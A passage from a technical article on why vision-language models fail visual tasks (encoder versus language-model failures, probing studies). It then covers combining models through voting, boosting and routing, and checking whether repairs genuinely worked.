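The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They looked for differences within the pairs and wrote 300 questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. They called the benchmark MMVP, for Multimodal Visual Patterns. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing between two options would score 25% on average.

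People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Only two models, GPT-4V and Gemini, scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. The gap is slightly smaller than it looks, because people were scored on single questions and the models on pairs. If people's mistakes were independent, they would have got about 92% of the pairs right (0.957²). These scores are evidence for the diagnosis, but they don't show how well current models perform, because the tested models date from late 2023.

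The original LLaVA scored only about 6%, well below chance. A model that gives the same answer for both images gets every pair wrong, because the correct answers differ, so LLaVA probably did this often. Tong and colleagues concluded that its encoder could not tell the images apart. They reordered the answer options and changed their notation to check that the wording was not the cause. But a model that ignores the images and answers from the question text alone would also give the same answer twice, and MMVP scores can't show which explanation is correct.

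### Larger encoders and mixed encoders

Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and text. They then tested ten CLIP-type encoders, with about 430 million to 5 billion weights, on 15 pairs per pattern. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two patterns, color and the state of an object. No encoder got more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs right, and the largest got 2.

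LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is weak evidence that CLIP caused their errors, because with nine patterns, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. Some patterns may also be hard for an encoder and a language model for separate reasons.

The proposed repair, mixture of features, gives the language model DINOv2's vectors as well as CLIP's. The additive version blends them before the connector:

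mixed vector = α × CLIP vector + (1 − α) × DINOv2 vector

The interleaved version sends each encoder's vectors through a separate connector and alternates the results, so the language model receives two tokens for each position in the image. Tong and colleagues measured both versions on MMVP and on a test of instruction following:

| Model | MMVP | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
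| LLaVA, blend with 50% DINOv2 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| LLaVA, blend with 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA, DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP only | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved | 28.0% | 82.7 |

Blending improved vision but weakened instruction following, probably because CLIP's vectors, shaped by captions, are easier for a language model to connect with words. Interleaving avoided this loss in LLaVA. It also doubled the number of image tokens, but the extra tokens don't explain the gain. When the researchers gave LLaVA even more CLIP tokens by raising the image resolution, it scored only 6.0%.

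The same table gives reason for caution about attributing the failures to weak vision. Every version of the original LLaVA scored below the 25% expected from guessing, even with DINOv2. LLaVA-1.5, which kept the CLIP encoder but had a newer language model and about four times as many instruction examples, scored 19 points higher than LLaVA at the same resolution. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 raised its score by only 3.3 points, or five of the 150 pairs, and lowered its instruction-following score by two points.

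### Reading the encoder directly

An encoder can give two images similar vectors without losing the information that distinguishes them. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, two vectors are 18 degrees apart, and that difference may contain the information needed to answer a question about the image. The comparison also used one summary vector per image, while the language model receives a vector for each patch.

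A probe tests for the information more directly. Researchers freeze the model, train a small classifier on its internal vectors, and check whether the classifier can answer the question for new images. If it can, the vectors contain the information in some form. To check that the probe is not memorizing its training examples, they can train another copy on shuffled labels. That copy should fail.

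In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with their own vision encoders. The four models had the same language model but different encoders, and only the connector had been trained jointly. In several tasks, the model must say which of four lettered points in one image matches a marked point in another. To test the encoder directly, the researchers chose the lettered point whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point. This required no training, and only the depth task needed a trained readout.

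| Task | CLIP read directly | Full model with CLIP | DINOv2 read directly | Full model with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point under new light or from a new angle | 53.2% | 18.1% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Same part of a similar object | 38.4% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Part with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Which of two objects is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
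| Which painting has the same style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Which image shows a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

Every full model did worse than its own encoder. Replacing the image with a blank one often made little difference. For example, the model with CLIP scored about 30% on matching parts of similar objects, with or without the real image. So the models were often ignoring the image, a possibility that MMVP could not rule out. This helps explain why a better encoder may bring so little benefit. On the first task, DINOv2 beat CLIP by 29 points when read directly, but the full model built on DINOv2 did no better than the one built on CLIP.

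Fu and colleagues then looked for the point where the information was lost. Direct readouts still worked after the connector and through most layers of the language model, so the information generally survived. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, changing the same number of weights each time. This resembles inoculation by fine-tuning, applied to one part at a time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks.

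The comparison puts the full models at a disadvantage. For the direct readout, the researchers specify which patches to compare and how, while a full model has to find the marked points and understand the question. The language model in the main experiment had also never been trained on images, but Fu and colleagues saw the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose components had been trained together.

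### A probe that seemed to support the first diagnosis

The answer can depend on the task. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the output of the encoder and the connector in several models. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5:

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
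| Naming dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

The encoder clearly distinguishes dog breeds, but LLaVA can't name them. Only 0.17% of its fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, which may be why. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion weights raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31% to 49%, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed near 91%.

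The encoder must hold more information about the positions of objects than Chandhok and colleagues' probe found. They agree with Tong and colleagues that the encoder is at fault here, since the probe reached only 50% where guessing gives 25%. But a 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5, which receives information about the picture only through its encoder, answered 74% of these questions correctly. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, so general knowledge can't explain the result. The probe read the average of all patch vectors, which blurs where each object is. A probe's failure is less informative than its success, because the probe may just be too weak.

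### "Encoded but Unused": counting the two kinds of failure

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each explanation applies. In a representation failure, the model's internal vectors lack the visual evidence for the correct answer. In a utilization failure, the vectors contain the evidence, but the model doesn't use it successfully. Language models have a similar distinction between facts they never stored and facts they stored but can't recall.

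They asked about the color, material or shape of an object, such as "What is the color of the car?", and gave the model a list of options. Their probe, VELens, works as follows:

1. It takes the vector of each image token at every layer of the language model. These tokens come before the question, so their vectors can depend only on the image.
2. It applies the model's output layer, which normally picks the next word, to each vector. This technique, called the logit lens, ranks every word in the vocabulary by how well it fits the vector.
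3. For each image token on the object, it calculates the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. If "yellow" outranks nine of ten other colors, the score is about 0.9.
4. It averages the scores over the object, which gives one number per layer. A small classifier learns from annotated photos which patterns of numbers mean that an object really has the property.

A separate probe checks whether the model's attention picks out the object. An error counts as a utilization failure if both probes give positive results.

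Veikherman and colleagues sampled 6,074 photos and tested two models with 7 billion weights each, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. The combined probe separated properties that objects had from ones they lacked with a score of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

### How far the estimate could be off

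The probe makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors that are utilization failures. The probe can find nothing either because it misses evidence that is there or because there is none:

P(finds nothing) = μ × P(finds nothing | encoded) + (1 − μ) × P(finds nothing | not encoded)

Dropping the first term, which can't be negative, leaves

μ ≥ 1 − P(finds nothing) / P(finds nothing | not encoded)

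Nobody can observe the last probability, because nobody knows which errors lack evidence. The researchers estimated it by adding enough noise to the object to weaken the evidence, but not so much that a person couldn't answer. They assumed that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise has weakened it.

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The lower bound of 77.5% implies that it found nothing in about 69% of the noisy versions (1 − 15.6/69.3 = 0.775). Qwen's lower bound is 61.0%. The researchers calculated an upper bound by blurring everything except the object, but the blurring made the evidence only slightly easier to detect, so the upper bound is less informative.

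The assumption could fail if the probe picks up indirect clues. For example, a model may associate bananas with yellow even if its encoder has lost the color of a particular banana. The probe might then find "yellow" without any evidence of color. Noise that makes the banana harder to recognize would remove this clue too. If the probe found nothing in only 40% of the cases that lacked evidence, LLaVA's lower bound would fall from 77.5% to 61%.

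VELens also has an easier task than the model. It is given the object's location, while the model has to find the object in photos that average more than 17 objects. VELens tests each property separately, so it may accept the correct color even when a wrong one ranks higher. Some answers counted as errors may also be reasonable, because the researchers merged the original labels into broad groups that count beige as white and octagonal as triangular.

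To test whether the models could use the evidence, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained. The change also made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and it requires someone to mark the object in advance.

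The exact percentages apply only to two fairly small models and three simple properties. The probe would need further development to cover counting, comparing objects or judging where things are. Other studies support the general direction of the result. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) used probes on four models with different encoders and traced the failure to judge a surface's slant to the point where the language model takes over from the encoder. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved accuracy in four model families without any training, by highlighting the image regions that the models' deeper layers had already picked out.

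### Things that have no name

One reason why a language model may leave visual evidence unused is that it has no word for what it sees. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested this by asking models to match things with and without names. A bicycle pedal has a common name, for example, but the joint between two tubes of the frame does not. They also compared stars and circles with random squiggles, and celebrities with computer-generated faces. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, along with a direct readout that compares vectors inside its language model:

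| What the model had to match | Answering at once | Reasoning first | Direct readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points on objects | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points on objects | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities the model recognizes | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The model left more of the available information unused when the squiggles and points had no names. Reasoning in words made it much worse at matching squiggles, because it invented misleading descriptions of them. The faces fit the explanation less well, because the gap between the readout and the model's best answer was almost the same for celebrities and strangers. Unknown faces may therefore just be harder to tell apart.

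Shahgir and colleagues then taught models arbitrary names for the squiggles, using tasks that did not involve matching. Before this training, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29% of the squiggles correctly, little better than guessing among four. After learning names of everyday objects for them, such as "cup" and "anchor", it matched 86%. With random strings of letters and digits as names, it matched 63%. The shapes were the same before and after, so the improvement can't come from easier images.

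The model did not need names to improve at matching. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model directly on 1,000 matching problems with squiggles, it matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. It also matched 99.4% of simple mazes, which it had never seen in training, but only 63% of the most complex ones. Its accuracy rose by 16 points on faces and 10.7 points on parts of objects. The model had apparently learned to compare images, a skill it had not gained from its earlier training.

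### What still supports better encoders

A harder counting task shows how much vision-language models can gain from training the language model, and where those gains may stop. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), models saw two opposite sides of an object made of 10 to 15 colored blocks and had to count the blocks of each color. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, while the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time.

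Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%, while a probe on the input to its language model recovered the exact counts for 65.0% of the objects. The probe had an advantage because it had trained on 800 similar objects. Fine-tuning the language model on the same 800 objects, with the encoder unchanged, raised the score to 68.6%. The encoder had therefore supplied enough information for at least two thirds of the objects.

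Even then, the model did not use its new skill consistently, a problem that replacing the encoder would not fix. When asked which colors were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images, but 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text.

The remaining gap between 68.6% and people's 93.3% could come from either the encoder or the language model. When the researchers showed the blocks as separate flat tiles, the original model got 52.4% of the answers right, or 89.8% if gold and yellow counted as the same color. The encoder may not distinguish the two colors well, or the language model may use their names inconsistently.

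Some evidence still favors better encoders. VELens found no evidence for the correct answer in 30% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors, and up to 39% of errors could be representation failures, given the lower bound on utilization failures. Fu and colleagues found that InternVL could not make up for its encoder on tasks where the encoder's own vectors were inadequate. Encoders also differed widely in their direct readouts. On matching points under new light or from a new angle, CLIP scored 53% and DINOv2 scored 82%. CLIP's weakness could become a real limit once a language model learns to use what it receives from the encoder, and DINOv2's higher score would then be valuable.

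A strong language model can also hide a weak encoder, so good final accuracy doesn't prove that the encoder is good. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual information in three CLIP-based models and found that the language model could make up for some of the loss.

For a team with a vision failure, these results favor training the language model on the failing task before replacing the encoder, which is cheaper and also tests the diagnosis. *DepthLM* showed that fine-tuning on text labels could make vision-language models about as accurate as specialized vision models at estimating distances without adding any components, although the researchers had to mark the relevant pixel in the image and account for differences between cameras. Some tasks may need more extensive training, however. *Beyond the Linear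 Separability Ceiling* (2025) found that activating abilities the language model already had was enough for recognizing concepts, but that complex relations required changes to its core weights.

### Register tokens: room for intermediate results

Some defects call for a change in design. CLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers, networks that compute the vector for each image patch using the vectors of other patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in maps of vision transformers' internal activity, often over plain background such as sky. In DINOv2, the spots came from about 2% of the patch vectors, which were far longer than the rest.

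Probes showed that these vectors held less information about their own patch than ordinary vectors did, but more about the image as a whole. The researchers concluded that the network was using uninformative patches to store intermediate results. They gave it a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. Training with registers removed the spots and made DINOv2's vectors much more useful for locating objects without labels.

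This repair requires retraining the encoder. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the spots to a small number of neurons and redirected their activity into one extra token while running the already trained network. This cleaned up the maps about as well as trained registers did. The network still needed the extra token to hold the information, but it did not have to be trained to use it.

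### Position embeddings for digits

Adding two long numbers requires lining up digits of the same place value. A transformer normally receives each token's position in the whole text rather than within its number, which makes it hard to match the 37th digit of one number with the 37th digit of another. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, identified this as a main reason transformers fail at long additions.

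Their fix, Abacus embeddings, adds to each digit a vector encoding the digit's position within its number. They wrote the numbers backwards, so that 352 + 48 becomes 253 + 84. The units, 2 and 8, then both have position 1, and the tens, 5 and 4, both have position 2. During training, the count starts from a random number instead of always from 1, so that a model trained on short numbers also learns the vectors for later positions.

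Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could then add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The best results also required changes to the network's layers, including using the same ones several times, so the embeddings alone do not explain the 99% accuracy.

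## Combining models that make different errors

A team can correct some of a model's errors by combining it with other models instead of changing its internals. This can help only on inputs where at least one of the models is right. An ensemble runs every model on each input and combines their answers with a rule such as a majority vote. A router instead picks a single model for each input.

### When a majority vote helps

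Suppose three models each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so a majority vote scores 89.6%. If the models all fail on the same questions, the vote still scores 80%.

A vote can also do worse than its members. If three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and every pair shares ten mistakes that the third model doesn't make, the majority is wrong on 30 questions. The vote then scores 70%, while each model alone scores 80%.

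When models differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone, even if their errors are independent. For example, a vote between one model with 90% accuracy and two with 70% is correct 86.8% of the time. *Diversity Matters* (2026) points out that the loss is greater when the weaker models share mistakes. If the two weaker models always gave the same answer, they would decide every vote, and accuracy would fall to 70%.

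Comparing the models two at a time does not settle whether a vote will help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that groups of three or more models can have identical accuracies and pairwise correlations but fail together at different rates. Here are two ways for models A, B and C to fail on four yes/no questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
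|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on one. But the vote gets three questions right in the first case and only one in the second, while a perfect router would get three and four right, respectively. A team therefore has to measure the whole group on the same questions, including how often all the models are wrong at once, since no vote or router can fix those cases.

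### Where adding models stops helping

For numerical outputs such as forecasts, the usual way to combine models is to average them. Suppose m equally good models have errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the average's error is then

s²(r + (1 − r)/m)

Only the second term shrinks as the team adds models. The table shows the remaining variance as a share of a single model's:

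| Models | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 30 | 3% | 32% | 61% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models removes 32% of the variance, and adding 25 more removes only another 7%. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that all the models share. If every model forecasts ten cases too many, their average is also ten cases too high.

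Disease forecasts give a rough check on the formula. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, examined the COVID-19 ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combined 28 models. As a share of the error from assuming that nothing would change, the median model's error was 87%, the best single model's was 67% and the ensemble's was 66%. Among a subset of the models, forecast errors had an average correlation of about 0.60. For 28 models with that correlation, the formula gives an ensemble error variance that is 61% of a typical model's, or an error 78% as large. That would reduce the median model's 87% to 68%, close to the ensemble's actual 66%. The match may be partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the error figures from forecasts of deaths. The ensemble barely beat the best model, but it was still useful because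 nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the formula also applies to the share of models that vote correctly. Dividing m by 1 + (m − 1)r gives the number of independent models that would have the same variance. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

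### AdaBoost: training each model on the last one's errors

Boosting makes models differ on purpose, by training each new one to concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe it as a way to improve any learning algorithm. Their version, AdaBoost, dates from 1995 and is an early automatic form of the error analysis loop. It builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones, each of which only has to do better than guessing. Winston and Ortiz, in *Boosting notes*, give the steps for a yes/no task:

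1. Give every training example the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Find the classifier with the lowest error E, where E is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give that classifier a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − E)/E), so that more accurate classifiers count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and of each correctly classified one by e^(−α). Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
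5. Return to step 2. At the end, the classifiers decide by a weighted vote.

Suppose there are ten examples and the first classifier gets two wrong. Then E = 0.2, α = ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69, and e^α = 2:

| Examples | Starting weight | After multiplying | After rescaling | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 misclassified | 0.10 each | 0.20 each | 0.25 each | 0.5 |
| 8 correct | 0.10 each | 0.05 each | 0.0625 each | 0.5 |

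The misclassified examples now carry half of the weight, whatever the first classifier's error rate. The first classifier would score 50% on the reweighted data, so to beat guessing, the second must correctly classify some of the examples the first got wrong.

AdaBoost gives more weight to misclassified examples whatever the cause of the error, so wrong labels mislead it. A classifier that has learned the true pattern will disagree with a mislabeled example in every round. If the classifier's weighted error is 20%, each disagreement multiplies the example's weight by 2.5. If 1% of the examples are mislabeled and this happens three rounds in a row, they end up with about 16% of the total weight, and later classifiers learn to fit their wrong labels.

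*Boosting in the presence of label noise* (2013) traces the problem to this focus on difficult examples, which works only if those examples are labeled correctly. In *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014) corrupted labels at random and found that two variants, BrownBoost and RobustBoost, did significantly better than AdaBoost. These variants limit the influence of examples that are repeatedly misclassified.

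### Language models often choose the same wrong answer

Most teams that combine language models use existing ones, which weren't trained to make different errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 expert-reviewed questions with four options each. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

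The researchers attribute the vote's poor result to these shared errors, but the models' unequal quality probably contributed. The models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%. The vote beat that average by almost ten points, and only the top four models scored higher. A vote among those four would help separate the two explanations.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the group has the knowledge to answer them. But if 15 models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Chen's results also suggest that multiple choice makes a group of models look more capable than it is. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, the number that every model got wrong rose from zero to ten.

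Models share some failures that no voting rule can fix. Of the ten hardest legal questions, two depended on a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had a faulty answer option. Reading these errors shows how to fix them, such as by supplying the document or correcting the question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers. This makes it harder to build an ensemble of strong models with independent errors.

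Bugaud (2026) found in *Hidden Clones* that 17 vision-language models from eight families were equivalent to about three independent voters. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photos, a vote that gave more weight to accurate models scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best model. On GQA, another set, the vote scored slightly lower than the best model.

Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, so their shared mistakes could outvote a correct answer. Giving each family one vote corrected about a quarter of the VQAv2 questions on which the majority had outvoted the best model. But it lost 1.5 points on the much more common easy questions, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Bugaud got better results by training a small classifier to choose among the proposed answers, using features such as how many families gave each one. The classifier scored 66.5% on GQA, 2.2 points above the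 best model.

Chen tested majority voting in all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models of unequal accuracy. On average, the vote scored two points below the trio's best member on a mix of easier benchmarks and ten points below on a harder one. Chen then compared trios of similarly accurate models with three answers from the best model alone. The trios scored 2.7 points higher on average, but their 2.0-point advantage on mathematics problems could be due to chance.

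### Choosing members by how independently they fail

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested whether a program could learn which models to rely on. Fifteen models estimated the probability of events from a prediction market. To weight each model's estimate, Douven trained a logistic regression on 160 questions, then tested it on 94 whose outcomes became known only after all the models' training data ended.

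The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. The plain average of the models scored 0.313, and the regression scored 0.241, lower than any single model. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the plain average was worse than that and the regression only slightly better.

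The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost none with its accuracy. Douven concludes that the regression used differences between the models' errors instead of picking the best forecasters. With only 15 models, however, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.8. Nine models had negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when theirs rose. Negative weights can be useful if a model is wrong in a consistent way, but they make the combination very different from a vote.

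Measuring shared errors directly requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a substitute that doesn't. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compress together. If C(x) is the compressed size of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined together, then

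distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. Their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they shared more phrasing and structure, the combined file would be smaller and the distance lower. The researchers then shuffled the bytes of each answer to estimate how much of the distance came only from length and the mix of characters, and removed that part.

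Of all 501,942 possible groups of five models, they took the 200 most diverse and compared them with random groups of similar accuracy on ten benchmarks. An answer needed three of the five votes:

| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Random groups of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The selection removed about one wrong answer per hundred questions without increasing the computation needed to run the ensemble, since both kinds of group had five members. The result shows how to choose a better ensemble, but not whether that ensemble would beat its best member.

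### Routing by known weaknesses

A router can use the results of error analysis to choose a model for each input. In the earlier example of 1,000 photos, two models each got 900 right, but one was better by day and the other at night. Sending each photo to the model that is better at that time of day gets 860 day photos and 90 night photos right, or 950 in total.

Error analysis identifies the slices and measures each model's error rate on them. A router can use only slices that are recognizable before any model runs. It can send night photos to a different model, but it can't use a slice such as "photos in which the model misses a person".

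*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) automates this by clustering prompts and recording each model's error rate on every cluster. To add a new model, a team only has to run it on a small set of validation prompts. Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, use the same kind of clusters and send each one to the model with the lowest

score = error rate + λ × cost

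where cost runs from 0 for the cheapest model to 1 for the most expensive. Suppose a small model fails on 10% of one cluster and 40% of another, while a large model fails on 8% and 15%. With λ = 0.1, the first cluster goes to the small model (0.10 against 0.18) and the second to the large one (0.25 against 0.40). The operator sets a budget, and the program finds the λ that gives the best accuracy within it.

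Even in an easy cluster, the small model will get some questions wrong. Moslem and colleagues train a classifier on the small model's right and wrong answers. If the classifier predicts that a new answer is wrong, the question goes to the large model. On three benchmarks of telecommunications and mathematics questions, the system was about as accurate as its strongest model and cost less per token.

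In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routing methods on the same tests. When choosing among 13 leading models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. These figures use each router's best setting, so a team that must choose the setting in advance may gain less. Several routers did worse than GPT-5, including a commercial one that chose from a different pool of models.

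In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as assigning each dataset to its best model. They recognized broad subjects such as mathematics and programming but had trouble picking the right model for individual questions. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, two of the leading routers scored about 24%. Picking a model at random would have scored at most 15%.

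Chen found even less benefit when the best model was strong on everything. A perfect router over 15 models would have gained 4.4 points on a mix of benchmarks, but a simple trained router captured only 9% of that gain, a result consistent with no gain at all. Two stronger trained routers did worse than always using the best model. A language model given a description of each model's strengths sent every question to the best model. *LLMRank* (2025) also reports that many routers learn to send most questions to a single model.

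Routing therefore seems to save money more reliably than it raises accuracy. For questions about images, *MMR-Bench* (2026) found that routers sometimes matched or beat the best single model at about a third of the cost.

### What each option costs to run

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and a large one costs 10, and the small model can handle 70% of the questions:

| Option | Cost per question |
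|---|---|
| Large model alone | 10 |
| Vote among five large models | 50 |
| Router that sends 30% of questions to the large model | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 |
| Small model first, with 30% passed on to the large model | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
| Repaired small model | 1 |

The models in an ensemble can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest. When a system passes a question from one model to another, the user waits for both in turn. A team that uses its own hardware also has to keep every model in an ensemble or router loaded in memory.

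A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use, because it may write long answers. Moslem and colleagues measured each model's cost separately for each cluster, which cut the time per request by 20% to 22% on telecommunications mathematics compared with using one average cost per model. The best routing changed when they used two processors per model instead of one, so a team should recalculate it after changing its hardware.

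A repaired model takes the least computation to run, but the repair itself requires training. If that training takes 1 million units of computation and the repaired small model saves 2.7 units per question compared with the router, the savings make up for the training after about 370,000 questions, provided that the repaired model is as accurate. Merging specialists into one set of weights also requires only as much computation as running a single model. Mixing two vision encoders adds computation but still needs only one language model.

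## Checking whether a repair worked

Testing a repair on examples that the old model got wrong can overstate the repair's effect, because the changed model would get some of them right even if the repair had done nothing.

### Failures that disappear by themselves

Suppose a language model always answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, always fails 100, and has an even chance on the remaining 100. One run produces about 150 failures, about 50 of them on the even-chance questions. If an engineer makes a change that has no effect and retests the 150, about 25 will now pass, so the change appears to have fixed 17% of the failures.

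The model now answers about 25 of the original failures correctly, but it gets about 25 other questions wrong that it first got right by luck, so its accuracy on all 1,000 is still 85%. An engineer who retests only the original failures will miss the new ones.

As with edits to failed agent runs, the control is to rerun the unchanged model on the same failures, with the same settings and the same number of times, and compare pass rates. Keeping only questions that the model fails three times in a row reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Of the 100 questions that the model has an even chance of passing, about 12 would still fail all three times, and half of those would pass the next time.

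Turning off random sampling doesn't remove the effect either. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, always taking the most probable next token. Six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, mainly because the server processed many requests together. In a separate comparison, sending requests one at a time cut changed results from 16 to 4. When the researchers estimated each problem's success rate from 128 attempts, only one problem seemed to change.

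The same control shows which losses are real. Xu and colleagues trained the model on its own correct solutions and tested it on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it had previously solved. An unchanged model, tested the same number of times, typically lost about eight.

Single runs can also miss changes. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on about 2,000 exam questions, using ten answers per question as the reference. Single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over ten answers. Single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

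### Training a model on its own failures

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, repaired the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it in several ways, some of which gave contradictory results. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from annotated photos. The two questions in a pair differ in one detail and have opposite answers, such as "In the image, is there a car above a skateboard?" and the same question with "below". The model passes a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The pairs covered the presence, color, position, and number of objects, as well as negated statements. The model failed 22.2% of all pairs and 53.7% of those about position.

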